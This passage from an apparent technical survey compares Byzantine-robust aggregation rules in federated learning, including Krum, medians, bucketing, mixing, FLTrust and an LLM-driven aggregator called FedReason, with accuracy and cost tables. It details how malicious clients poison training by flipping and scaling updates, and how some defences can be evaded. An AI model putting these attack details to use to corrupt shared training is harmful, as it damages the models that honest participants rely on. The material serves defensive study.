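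In FedSV, a defence by Otmani and colleagues, the server tests combinations of client models on its own test data to estimate each client's *Shapley value*, the average amount by which adding that client changes a group's accuracy. Suppose random guessing scores 10%, an honest client's model scores 80% alone, an attacker's scores 10%, and the average of the two models scores 40%. The honest client adds 70 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 50. The attacker adds nothing if it comes first and removes 40 points if it comes second, so its value is −20.

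With 20 clients there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so the server samples random orders in pairs, each followed by its reverse. It smooths the values over time, sorts the clients into two groups and averages only the group with the higher values. FedSV performed close to attack-free FedAvg even when half the clients were malicious, while both versions of Multi-Krum failed at that share. FedSV can pass the one-half limit because it judges clients using its test data rather than by agreement with the majority.

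In this comparison, FedSV has information that the other rules lack. The experiments also added no penalty for splitting the clients into two groups, and splitting a set of numbers in two never increases the spread within the groups. The server therefore always discards the lower group, even when every client is honest. The tests started at 20% attackers, so they don't measure how much this reduces accuracy when there are none.

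### Four clients and one attacker

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, four clients jointly train a 30,018-parameter model to predict how many flights an engine has left before it fails. The data come from C-MAPSS, NASA's simulator of turbofan engines. Two clients hold data on engines with one type of fault, and the other two hold data on engines with two types. One client attacks by multiplying its update by −10 or −2, and each attack ran with five random seeds.

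The error here is the root-mean-square error in flight cycles, so lower is better.

| Training | Attack | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | None | 13.77 |
| Each client alone | None | 17.92 ± 1.52 |
| FedAvg | None | 17.95 |
| FedAvg | Multiplier −2 | 73.60 |
| FedAvg | Multiplier −10 | 84.03 |
| Krum, f = 1 | Multiplier −2 | 23.81 ± 10.01 |
| Krum, f = 1 | Multiplier −10 | 23.81 ± 10.01 |

Both FedAvg results under attack are useless. The target ranges from 0 to 125 cycles, so if the same cap applies to the test engines, a model that always predicted 62.5 would have an error of at most 62.5. The team reports the best round of each run, so these figures don't come from a model that learned well and then got much worse near the end.

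The result at −2 is worse than the simple FedAvg formula suggests. With one attacker in four and s = 2, the factor is 0.25, which should still allow slow progress. But the formula assumes that the attacker's honest update resembles the average. On any parameter where that update is more than 1.5 times the other three clients' average, doubling and reversing it outweighs those clients combined. Differences this large are plausible here because the clients' engines fail in different ways.

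Krum limits the damage, but its average error is still above the 17.92 that clients reach by training alone. Error varies widely between seeds, so five runs are too few to show how much worse Krum is.

Krum measures Euclidean distance, which depends on both direction and scale. This contradicts the aircraft-engine team's explanation that Krum's results are identical at −2 and −10 because the rule depends only on direction. For example, multiplying an honest update by +10 leaves its direction unchanged but would normally cause Krum to reject it. Xie and colleagues also showed that Krum can accept a reversed update if it is small enough.

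More likely, Krum picks the same honest client in both cases. With n = 4 and f = 1, each score contains the distance to only one neighbour, so Krum returns one of the two updates that are closest together. At s = 2, a reversed update is already farther from every honest update than the two closest honest updates are from each other, so moving it farther away does not change which pair is closest. If Krum makes the same choice in every round, the training runs are identical, which would explain why the means and standard deviations match to two decimals.

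Selecting from the closest pair may also explain part of Krum's higher error. When one client attacks, two of the three honest clients share a fault pattern and the third has a different one. If the first two usually form the closest pair, the model learns little from the third, which holds the only honest data on its fault pattern.

Krum's guarantee doesn't cover this four-client experiment, as the team acknowledges, because the condition n > 2f + 2 requires at least five clients for one attacker. Krum can still compute a score with four clients, but any success is an empirical result that the theory doesn't guarantee. The team repeated the tests with six clients, which is enough for one attacker but not for two, which require seven.

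In another test from the same study, two of the four clients attacked at −10. The trimmed mean and the median failed as badly as FedAvg, while Krum withstood the attack. With four clients and one value cut from each end, the trimmed mean and the median are identical, since both average the middle two values in each coordinate. If both attackers' values fall on the same side of the honest ones, that average always includes one of them.

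Krum succeeded with half the clients attacking because each attacker reversed its own update and scaled it by 10. The scaling multiplied the squared distance between the attackers' updates by 100, so the two honest clients' updates were much closer together. If the attackers had sent identical vectors, the distance between them would have been zero, and Krum would have selected one of those vectors.

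### Why rankings differ between studies

The main settings of the four studies differ in almost every column.

| Study | Dataset | n | f | Attack variant | s | Data split | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (Fed-Credit) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1–3 | Reversed model weights | 1 | IID, or Dirichlet with α not stated | Not stated |
| Otmani and colleagues | MNIST | 20 | 4–10 | Reversed model weights | 1 | Three classes per client | 20 runs |
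| Karakulev and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 4, 8 or up to 9 | Own-update flipping | 4 | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 or 1.0 | Not stated |
| Aircraft-engine paper | C-MAPSS | 4 | 1, or 2 at s = 10 | Own-update flipping | 2 or 10 | By fault type | 5 |

The clearest reversal in ranking is between Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median. With 40% attackers on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum led by 24 points in the experiments of Karakulev and colleagues. In the Fed-Credit tests, with 30% attackers on skewed CIFAR-10, the median led by 64.42% to 60.69%. The two sets of tests differ in the attackers' share, the scale and what the attackers reversed, but accuracy without an attack explains much of the Fed-Credit result. The median already led by 67.84% to 62.45% before the attack, which narrowed the gap.

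The number of updates that Multi-Krum averages could account for that difference. Karakulev and colleagues discarded only as many updates as there were attackers and averaged the rest. The Fed-Credit paper describes its Krum and Multi-Krum as relying on one or a few updates, which discards much more honest data. The Bayesian paper's results list Multi-Krum as "Krum".

Ranking the rules by how much accuracy they lose under attack, instead of by final accuracy, changes the order again. In the Fed-Credit tests on skewed MNIST, three attackers lowered the accuracy of Multi-Krum by 0.13 points, the median by 0.74 and the geometric median by 2.62. Multi-Krum lost the least but was still less accurate under attack than both medians, because its accuracy was lower without attackers.

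How the rules rank can also depend on how a study combines its results. *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022) covers 72 cases, from two image datasets, four attacks, three attacker shares and three degrees of skew. Krum was the most robust rule in 57% of them, and the median came second. In one comparison on Fashion-MNIST, Krum ranked first nine times and the trimmed mean three times, but the trimmed mean had the higher average (53.69% against 51.32%). This can happen when a rule often wins by small margins but loses heavily in other cases.

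Chance may account for some of the remaining differences. Krum's standard deviation of 10 cycles in the aircraft-engine tests is larger than the gap between its average error and FedAvg's without an attack. The comparison by Mazumdar, Rakesh and Samanta used one run per setting, so variation of that size could easily change which rule comes first.

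## Accuracy when clients hold different data

Label skew alone can sharply lower accuracy. When Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues reduced the Dirichlet parameter α from 0.5 to 0.1, FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.34% to 65.72% with no attackers. Robust rules can lose even more because they may discard honest updates as outliers, as González and colleagues point out.

A rule's accuracy under attack reflects two losses. Its *clean loss* is how much less accurate it is than FedAvg when every client is honest. Its *attack loss* is the further drop in accuracy when attackers take part.

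### Separating the two losses

Two studies of sign flipping on skewed CIFAR-10 data measured accuracy with and without attackers. In the FedReason experiment, Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with α = 0.5 while three of ten clients reversed their updates at s = 3. They gave Krum the true number of attackers and set the trimmed mean to cut 30% of the values from each end, so both rules used the correct f.

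Tripathi and colleagues trained a much smaller network, with about 10,000 parameters, on 100 clients with α = 0.1. The server picked ten clients per round. In the results below, two of the ten were attackers that each sent the negative of an honest update (s = 1). This attack would leave FedAvg with 0.6 times the honest mean, so it is milder than the attack on the ResNet-18, which reverses the average.

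The second study's accuracies are averages over all rounds, so they are lower than final accuracies. The study also didn't include FedAvg, so its clean loss in the table is relative to the geometric median, the most accurate rule without an attack. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Experiment | Rule | No attack (%) | Under attack (%) | Clean loss | Attack loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
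| ResNet-18, α = 0.5 | FedAvg | 87.34 | 10.00 | – | 77.3 |
| | Coordinate-wise median | 84.94 | 57.17 | 2.4 | 27.8 |
| | Trimmed mean | 86.07 | 51.44 | 1.3 | 34.6 |
| | Krum | 52.95 | 51.82 | 34.4 | 1.1 |
| | FLTrust | 87.81 | 85.95 | −0.5 | 1.9 |
| | FedReason | 87.77 | 85.24 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| Small network, α = 0.1 | Geometric median | 57.80 | 52.07 | – | 5.7 |
| | Trimmed mean | 55.19 | 49.06 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
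| | Multi-Krum | 51.67 | 50.89 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| | DnC-PMF | 51.64 | 50.90 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| | Coordinate-wise median | 47.95 | 43.59 | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| | DnC-Cluster | 46.54 | 19.73 | 11.3 | 26.8 |
| | SpectralKrum | 44.50 | 49.73 | 13.3 | −5.2 |
| | Bulyan | 38.97 | 41.37 | 18.8 | −2.4 |
| | Krum | 26.78 | 26.39 | 31.0 | 0.4 |

In both studies, almost all of the accuracy Krum loses under attack is accuracy it also loses without one. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the attackers did not send identical vectors, and Krum never used their updates. However, it used the update of only one of the seven honest clients in each round. When the attackers flipped labels instead of signs, Krum scored 52.70%, nearly the same as without an attack.

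On the ResNet-18, by contrast, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean lose little accuracy without an attack but a lot under attack. On average, attackers kept about 10% of the weight under either rule, compared with 29% under FedAvg. Slow training probably explains part of the accuracy lost under attack. Training lasted only 60 rounds, and by the earlier formula for own-update flipping, the median keeps only half of the honest mean on noisy parameters with this share of attackers and this scale.

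Some accuracy loss under attack is unavoidable, because even a perfect filter excludes whatever the attackers' data would have contributed. FLTrust gave the attackers zero weight and still lost 1.9 points of accuracy, and the missing data may explain most of that drop.

On the small network, the trimmed mean is 3.5 points more accurate than Multi-Krum without an attack and 1.8 points less accurate under attack. If every training run had the same chance of facing this attack, the trimmed mean would have the higher average accuracy as long as that chance was below about 66%.

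DnC-Cluster and DnC-PMF both reduce the updates to a few main directions of variation. DnC-PMF then filters updates by the size of their projections, while DnC-Cluster groups them and keeps a subset. Tripathi and colleagues report that DnC-Cluster's accuracy fell to chance level early under sign flipping and stayed there. It did not collapse under label flipping, where it averaged 50.37%. Perhaps honest clients with very different data don't form a single group, which can also cause SignGuard to keep the wrong clients.

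### What two seeds can support

For the ResNet-18, the clean figures for FedAvg and FedReason come from three random seeds, and all other figures come from two. The clean accuracy losses for the median, trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust are therefore measured against FedAvg on the same two seeds, where it averaged 87.32%. With only two runs, the published mean and standard deviation are enough to calculate both results.

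| Rule | Two runs without an attack (%) | Two runs under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 81.5 and 88.4 | 55.7 and 58.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.2 and 87.9 | 47.3 and 55.6 |
| Krum | 44.5 and 61.4 | 44.5 and 59.1 |
| FLTrust | 87.8 and 87.9 | 85.3 and 86.6 |

These runs don't establish a ranking of the median, trimmed mean and Krum under attack, because one of Krum's two results is higher than all four of the others and one is lower. They also don't establish that the median loses accuracy when there is no attack, since one of its runs beat all three FedAvg runs.

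The large differences are more convincing. Under attack, FLTrust's worse run is 26 points above the best run from any of the other three rules, and Krum's better clean run is more than 25 points below FedAvg. However, the evidence for these differences is their size relative to the spread, because with two seeds, a two-sided test that uses only which rule won each seed cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

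Tripathi and colleagues averaged over repeated runs but give no spread for these figures. Sign flipping should not help a model learn, yet SpectralKrum scored 5.2 points higher under attack than without it. This suggests that differences of about five points can come from chance or from a change in settings, so the geometric median's 5.7-point drop under attack is also uncertain.

### How SpectralKrum works

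SpectralKrum tries to make honest updates easier to compare by ignoring most of the ways in which they differ. It relies on the observation that the combined updates of successive rounds mostly vary along a small number of directions. Each round has four steps:

1. The server takes the last 50 aggregates, removes the longest and shortest 10%, and finds the main directions in which the rest vary.
2. It projects each new update onto those directions, which reduces about 10,000 numbers to at most a few dozen.
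3. It computes Krum's scores on the projections and keeps the n − f − 2 updates with the lowest scores.
4. It removes any update whose *remainder*, the part outside the main directions, is longer than 98% of the remainders of past aggregates. It then averages the rest.

The published settings specify 50 directions, but the 40 aggregates left after trimming can yield at most 40, so the actual number must have been smaller.

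Tripathi and colleagues count sign flipping among the attacks that leave detectable traces outside the main directions. But at s = 1, reversing an update also reverses its remainder without changing the remainder's length, so the fourth step treats the honest and flipped updates alike. Any protection against this attack must come from the Krum scores in the third step. Multi-Krum, which uses the same kind of score without the projection, did slightly better than SpectralKrum under attack and much better without an attack. SpectralKrum was also the slowest rule in the study.

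### Bucketing

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposes a way to reduce clean loss without replacing the aggregation rule. It starts from an extreme case in which a rule ignores an honest minority. If just over half of the clients hold +1 and the rest hold −1, the mean is close to zero, but Krum and both medians return +1.

In *bucketing*, the server shuffles the updates, splits them into small buckets, averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. Averaging k clients per bucket reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of k. However, one attacker can corrupt a whole bucket, so the share of corrupted inputs can grow by a factor of k.

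Karimireddy and colleagues measured clean loss on MNIST with 24 honest clients. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the clients, and made each digit about half as common as the one before. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | Without bucketing | Buckets of two |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 |
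| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 |

The test images had the same imbalance, with the two most common digits making up about 75% of them and the top three about 88%. The models trained with the medians scored 80% to 83%, so they had learned little beyond two or three digits. Bucketing recovered most of the lost accuracy for both medians, while centred clipping had not lost any.

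In the earlier case of ten honest clients, seven send 0 and three send 1, so the mean is 0.3 and the median is 0. If the clients are paired at random into five buckets, the three 1s land in different buckets two thirds of the time. The bucket averages are then 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a median of 0.5. Otherwise, two of the 1s share a bucket and the median is 0. Over many rounds the output averages 0.33, close to the mean of 0.3, so the minority has about the right influence.

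Suppose the three clients are attackers that send −3μ, while all seven honest clients send μ. Without bucketing, the median is μ and the attack has no effect. With random pairs, a bucket that contains one attacker and one honest client averages −μ. Two thirds of the time, three of the five buckets are mixed this way, and the median is −μ. The model therefore moves backwards on average, even though the honest clients agree.

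The theory in *Bucketing* excludes this case. It sets the largest safe bucket size by dividing the share of attackers the rule can tolerate by the actual share and rounding down. The tolerable share for either median is just under one half, which allows buckets of two with 20% attackers but only buckets of one (no bucketing) with 30%. For Krum, the proven limit is just under one quarter, so buckets of two require fewer than 12.5% attackers.

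Karimireddy and colleagues also tested bucketing against sign flipping at s = 1 and mean flipping at s = 0.1, with five attackers among 25 clients and strongly skewed data. They present these results as curves and report that bucketing improved almost every rule under almost every attack.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Nearest-neighbour mixing also averages updates before the server applies a robust rule, but it chooses each group of n − f updates by distance instead of at random. *Fixing by Mixing* argues that random grouping makes the worst case much worse.

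Mixing also weakens the attackers' own vectors. Suppose f attackers all send −sμ and the honest updates are close to μ. Each attacker's n − f nearest updates include all f malicious ones and n − 2f honest ones, so mixing replaces its update with

[(n − 2f) − f·s] / (n − f) · μ

Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each client's update with the average of the updates closest to it, including its own. With four attackers among 17 clients, each average covers 13 updates. Suppose every attacker sends −sμ, where μ is the mean honest update and s is the strength of the attack. An attacker's average then includes the four malicious updates and nine honest ones. If those nine average μ, mixing turns −μ into 0.38μ and −3μ into −0.23μ, so an attacker at s = 1 pushes the model in the honest direction.

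The following results from *Fixing by Mixing* use this number of clients and attackers on MNIST with α = 0.1. Each figure is the model's highest accuracy during training, in per cent, averaged over five seeds. For mean flipping, the attackers optimised their scale.

| Rule | Sign flipping, rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing | Mean flipping, rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
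| Krum | 51.17 | 47.54 | 82.44 | 10.28 | 36.10 | 70.07 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 91.30 | 86.33 | 65.61 | 44.73 | 75.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.96 | 50.96 | 85.10 | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 50.96 | 84.78 | 69.96 | 42.80 | 79.91 |

Mixing improved every rule's accuracy under both attacks. Under sign flipping, it raised the accuracy of the two coordinate-wise rules by 57 points, far more than the standard deviation between seeds of about 10 points. Bucketing was less reliable. It gave the geometric median the highest accuracy of all under sign flipping, but under mean flipping it lowered that rule's accuracy by 21 points and the trimmed mean's by 27.

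The bucketed median and bucketed trimmed mean have identical scores, as expected if 17 clients formed nine buckets and the trimmed mean cut four values from each end, leaving only the median.

Under sign flipping, the rules with mixing were still 12 to 16 points less accurate than plain averaging without attackers, which reached 98.03%. The comparison doesn't include each robust rule's accuracy without an attack, so this gap can't be divided into the loss caused by the attack and the loss the rule would cause anyway.

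The worst-case theory does not explain these gains. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that mixing changes a rule's error measure κ to at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

With mixing, the bound κ′ approaches zero as the share of attackers does, whereas Krum's κ without mixing never falls below 6. But mixing improves Krum's bound only when fewer than about 10% of clients attack. With four attackers among 17 clients, it worsens the bound from 8.7 to 23.8.

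Mixing can also fail to remove a clean loss. In the example with seven 0s and three 1s, a server that guards against three attackers replaces each value with the average of the seven values closest to it, including itself. Each 0 stays 0 because it is averaged with the other six 0s. Each 1 becomes 3/7 because it is averaged with the other two 1s and four 0s. The median of the mixed values is still 0.

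### Why updates alone are not enough

If an honest client's data are unusual enough, its update looks the same as an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues used this to prove that when client gradients differ from their average by a typical amount ζ, no training method can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of δζ², however long it runs. The result covers every way of combining the clients' updates, including bucketing, mixing and sign votes. Sign votes also have trouble with skewed data because they pull the model towards a median.

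Models large enough to fit every client's data at once are an exception. At the best parameters of such a model, every honest client's gradient is zero, so these gradients become more similar as training proceeds, and the attackers' updates become easier to recognise. For this case, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training converges to an exact solution, provided that the differences between clients' gradients shrink fast enough along with the overall gradient.

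A server can also avoid the limit if it has information that doesn't come from the clients, such as a *root dataset* (a small trusted set of labelled examples).

### FLTrust and the sign of a cosine

In *FLTrust* (2020), the server trains on its root dataset each round, just as a client would, and obtains its own update u₀. It gives each client a trust score based on the cosine similarity between the client's update and u₀:

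tᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀))

It then rescales every client's update to the length of u₀ and takes the weighted average:

Σ tᵢ · (‖u₀‖ / ‖uᵢ‖) · uᵢ / Σ tᵢ

Reversing an update changes the sign of its cosine, and scaling it has no effect:

cos(−s·u, u₀) = −cos(u, u₀)

If an honest update would have a positive cosine with u₀, its reversed version has a negative cosine, so FLTrust gives it zero weight whatever the value of s. This handles both the very long reversed updates that ruin FedAvg and the very short ones that can defeat Krum. FLTrust also doesn't need f or an honest majority.

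In the running example, suppose the root data have the same class mix as the honest clients' combined data, so u₀ is (5, 0.8). The five honest clients have cosines between 0.94 and 1.00, and the two attackers are at −0.999. The server returns (4.91, 0.81) at any s, very close to the honest mean. Client e keeps nearly full weight, although several other rules discard it.

A server could instead keep the negative weight, which would turn a reversed update back in the right direction, much as signSGD-FD does with votes. *FLTrust* sets the weight to zero because using updates with negative cosines still harmed the model in its experiments.

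Those experiments provide further evidence on clean loss, although they did not include plain sign flipping. On skewed CIFAR-10 data with 100 clients and a root dataset of 100 images, FedAvg misclassified 16% of test images without an attack. The error was 18% for FLTrust, 24% for the trimmed mean, 25% for the median and 54% for Krum. Krum's clean loss of 38 points is close to the 34 points on the ResNet-18. When 20% of clients used an attack designed against the trimmed mean, the trimmed mean's error rose to 72% and FLTrust's to 20%. An attack designed against FLTrust also raised its error to 20%.

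FLTrust can lose more accuracy than this when there is no attack. In the Fed-Credit tests on MNIST, it was 24 points less accurate than FedAvg. The rescaling may be responsible. A server that trains for one pass on a small root dataset takes only a few steps, so u₀ is short, and the server shortens every client's update to match. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues avoided this by training the root model for as many steps as the median client.

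The convergence guarantee in *FLTrust* holds for any number of attackers, but it assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution. Its error bound contains a factor of roughly √(d/N), where N is the number of root examples. For the ResNet-18 with 500 root images, that factor is about 150, so the guarantee is of little use for a model of this size.

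### Whether servers can obtain root data

*FLTrust* argues that collecting 100 examples is usually affordable. A company can pay people to label some digits, and Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create clean data for next-word prediction. Tripathi and colleagues object that servers coordinating many phones or other devices often have no labelled data, and that collecting some undermines the privacy that motivated federated learning.

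The objection is weaker when the service provider has already trained a model on its own data. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a provider trains an image model centrally before clients fine-tune it. The provider keeps 100 clean images per class from that first stage, 1,000 in total, and uses them for FLTrust with almost no extra overhead. If every client gets a trust score of zero in a round, the server applies its own update.

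The server's data must also be representative. In the later round of the running example, the first parameter has converged and the honest updates are (−1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the root dataset contains only class B, u₀ is (0, −2) and only client e has a positive cosine. The server then returns (0, −2), although the honest mean is (0, 0.8), so the model moves backwards even with no attacker present.

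Even a representative root dataset can hurt a minority here. With u₀ = (0, 0.8), honest client e gets zero weight because the cosine between its update and u₀ is −1. An attacker with e's data that reversed its update would send (0, 1) and receive full trust.

*FLTrust* tests root data that over-represent one class, and reports that the method works as long as the root data don't differ too much from the overall data. The 85.95% on the ResNet-18 comes from a very favourable case, in which the root data were a class-balanced sample of 500 images from the training set the clients used. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues did not test biased or mislabelled root data.

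### How a language model chose whom to exclude

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues' method, FedReason, uses the same 500 images without training on them. Every ten rounds, the server calls a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The language model runs code on the server to examine the clients' updates, can test a few candidate models on these images, and writes a short aggregation program. The server uses that program until the next call.

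In the first round of one sign-flipping run, each client's update was compared with the average of the other nine to identify attackers. This check flagged all seven honest clients as suspicious. If each honest client sends roughly μ and each of the three attackers sends −3μ, the other nine updates for an honest client add up to roughly 6μ − 3 × 3μ = −3μ, so its own update appears to point the wrong way.

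The language model instead used the median cosine similarity between each client's update and the other clients' updates, which three long updates cannot dominate. It also found that three updates were about three times the median length, had positive cosine similarities with one another, and had a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the average of the other seven. It inferred that the three clients were carrying out a coordinated attack.

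Its program flagged a client if either of two conditions held:

- The client's update was more than three times the median length.
- The client's median cosine with the others was negative and at least 0.05 below the median for all clients.

The program excluded any client that it flagged in the current round or had flagged often in the past. It then shortened any long updates from the remaining clients and averaged all of their updates. The length test alone would have been unreliable, because the length of a typical update multiplied by −3 is right at the threshold.

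In both runs, FedReason excluded all three attackers from the first round and kept all seven honest clients. The 500 images contributed little to this decision. Excluding the attackers raised accuracy on the images only from 11.4% to 12.6%, a change the language model classified as noise. Clean images don't protect a server unless it can also exclude clients. A control method, ProxySel, used the images each round to choose between three versions of averaging, but all three included the attackers, and its accuracy stayed at 10%.

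The exclusion rule is also less general than it may appear from these two runs. The language model was told that clients might be malicious and given the suggestion of using cosines to reduce their weight. The attackers did not try to evade the program's checks. At s = 1, the length test would give no information, so the program would have to rely on cosines, which are less reliable under skew.

In other runs without attackers, skewed data led the language model to penalize honest clients. At α = 0.1, a cosine rule in its program reduced the weight of two honest clients in several rounds, and the effect on accuracy was unclear. In another run, where some clients trained narrower versions of the network, two clients had no images of one class, so their honest updates made the network less likely to predict that class. The language model misclassified this as label flipping and excluded both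 clients in 36 of the last 40 rounds.

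## Computing, memory and communication costs

A server that averages updates does very little work, because it only adds each update to a running total and then deletes it. Most robust rules take longer, and many must keep every update in memory until the last one arrives. Computing time and memory use both depend on the number of clients n and the number of parameters d.

### How the costs grow

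The table gives the *order* of each rule's cost, ignoring constant factors and smaller terms. Doubling the number of clients doubles a time of order nd and quadruples one of order n²d.

| Rule | Time | Memory | Operation that takes longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | nd | d | Adding updates to a running total |
| Majority vote | nd | d | Adding votes to a counter |
| FLTrust | nd, plus training | d | Training on the root dataset |
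| SignGuard | nd | nd | Measuring the length of each update |
| Coordinate-wise median | nd log n | nd | Sorting n values on each coordinate |
| Trimmed mean | nd log n | nd | Sorting n values on each coordinate |
| Geometric median, k passes | knd | nd | Measuring distances to the current estimate |
| Krum | n²d | nd | Measuring distances between all pairs |
| Multi-Krum | n²d | nd | Measuring distances between all pairs |
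| Bulyan | n²d | nd | Measuring distances between all pairs |
| FedSECA | n²d | nd | Comparing signs between all pairs |

FLTrust needs little memory because the server has its own update u₀ before it combines the others. The server can score each client's update on arrival, add the rescaled version to a total and delete the original. Centred clipping with a single pass works the same way. With SignGuard, the server has to wait for all the updates, because it shortens them to their median length. SignGuard's clustering step uses only a few numbers per client, so it doesn't need more computation or memory as d grows.

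Some implementations need less computation or memory than the table lists. A server can find a median without fully sorting the values, which removes the log n factor. For a trimmed mean that cuts f values from each end, the server needs to store only the f largest and f smallest values received so far on each coordinate, plus a running total of the rest. With 100 clients and f = 10, that is 21 numbers per coordinate instead of 100.

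Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly, but the distances between updates don't change between runs, so the server can compute them once and reuse them. With ten clients, one of them an attacker, this takes 45 distance calculations. Some implementations recompute the distances for each of the eight selections, which takes 164 calculations. For large groups, their running time grows with n³d, where n is the number of clients and d is the number of values in each update.

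### An example with 11 million parameters

A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 11.17 million parameters. At 32 bits per number, one update takes 44.7 MB, and 100 stored updates take 4.5 GB. If clients send only signs, each update takes 1.4 MB, and the server needs only one running counter per coordinate. With up to 127 clients, 8-bit counters are large enough and take 11.2 MB in total.

Krum computes the distance between every pair of client updates. Each distance takes 3d operations, because the server subtracts, squares and adds on each of the d coordinates. Ten clients form 45 pairs, which take about 1.5 billion operations in total, and 100 clients form 4,950 pairs, which take about 166 billion. Storing the distances takes almost no memory.

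The next table estimates the main work for each rule, counting each addition, subtraction, multiplication or comparison as one operation. The estimates assume three passes for the geometric median and exclude FLTrust's training on the root dataset.

| Rule | Operations, 10 clients | Operations, 100 clients | Memory, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, equal weights | 0.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 45 MB |
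| Majority vote | 0.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 11 MB |
| Median or trimmed mean | 0.4 billion | 7.4 billion | 4.5 GB |
| SignGuard | 0.5 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.5 GB |
| FLTrust | 0.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 89 MB |
| FedSECA, sign comparisons only | 1.0 billion | 111 billion | 4.5 GB |
| Krum | 1.5 billion | 166 billion | 4.5 GB |
| Geometric median | 1.7 billion | 17 billion | 4.5 GB |

With ten clients, the differences in computing time hardly matter, because a processor that performs 100 billion operations per second would compute Krum's distances in 0.015 seconds. With 100 clients, the same processor would need 1.7 seconds, and Krum would take about ten times as many operations as the geometric median.

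### When sign-based rules are expensive

A majority vote takes as little computation as averaging, but FedSECA compares the signs of every pair of updates. In a straightforward implementation, each comparison takes a multiplication and an addition per coordinate, only a third fewer operations than each of Krum's distances. FedSECA also uses the full values in its later steps, so the server must receive and store complete updates.

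The server can speed up the comparisons by packing 64 signs into one machine word. One instruction then finds every coordinate where two words differ, and another counts them. For 100 clients, this reduces the work from 111 billion operations to about 0.9 billion word comparisons, each taking a few instructions. Updates that contain zeros need a second bit per coordinate. The number of comparisons still grows with n².

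Some rules that appear to compare every pair of updates can be computed without doing so. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) proposed FedDAB in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*. This filter checks signs and computes each client's average cosine similarity with all the others. The server can compute this average by scaling every update to length one, adding them up, and comparing each update with the total, which takes time of order nd.

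This shortcut doesn't work for FedSECA, which reduces each pair's concordance to +1, 0 or −1 before adding the results, or for the version of SignGuard-Sim that takes a median over all pairs. That version needs about as many operations as FedSECA. Comparing each update with the previous round's aggregate instead keeps the time at order nd.

### Measured times

Tripathi and colleagues measured how long each rule took per round in their SpectralKrum experiments.

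| Rule | Mean time per round (ms) |
|---|---|
| Krum | 7.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 8.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 29.4 |
| Geometric median | 76.4 |
| DnC-PMF | 167.3 |
| DnC-Cluster | 368.2 |
| Bulyan | 401.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 406.2 |
| SpectralKrum | 1,311.7 |

These times come from a network with about 10,000 parameters and ten clients per round. At that size, computing Krum's distances takes about 1.35 million operations, which a modern processor can finish in around a millisecond or less. The median needs only about 0.33 million comparisons, yet it took four times as long as Krum. The ranking therefore reflects how the rules were coded more than how much computation they require.

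The trimmed mean took 14 times as long as the median, although sorting the values once is enough to compute both. The server ran Python code with the numerical library NumPy, which is fast when one call processes a large array but has a fixed overhead of microseconds per call. A program that handles the coordinates one at a time incurs this overhead at least 10,000 times. The trimmed mean's 406.2 ms is 41 microseconds per coordinate, which is plausible for a few small calls. Bulyan took almost the same time, and Tripathi and colleagues describe its second step as a trimmed mean, so the two rules probably share the slow code.

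If the time per coordinate stayed the same, the trimmed mean would take about 7.6 minutes per round for the 11-million-parameter model, but sorting all coordinates in one array call should take seconds. Tripathi and colleagues call their comparison fair because every rule ran on the same hardware and software, but this doesn't correct for differences in how well they implemented each rule.

SpectralKrum's slowness is easier to explain, because it recomputes its main directions from the stored aggregates in every round. On a larger model, the projected vectors would still have at most a few dozen numbers, so the Krum step would still take little computation, but finding the directions would take more as the model dimension d grows.

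Zhang and colleagues timed aggregation on a graphics processor using ResNet9, a larger network. Multi-Krum, FedDAB and three other defences each took between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, while the geometric median took much longer. They attribute the difference to computing the geometric median on every coordinate, but this rule operates on whole updates. With 20 clients, their default, three passes of the geometric median should take about half as many operations as computing Krum's distances. The extra time more likely comes from additional passes or the implementation.

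### The cost of keeping past updates

Some defences also store information from earlier rounds. The table shows how much memory this would take for the 11.17-million-parameter model and 100 clients.

| Defence | What the server keeps between rounds | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | Previous aggregate | 45 MB |
| SpectralKrum | Last 50 aggregates | 2.2 GB |
| signSGD-FD | One error estimate per client and coordinate | 4.5 GB |
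| FedDAB, 2 bits per sign | Last three sign vectors per client | 0.8 GB |
| FedDAB, 32 bits per sign | Last three sign vectors per client | 13.4 GB |

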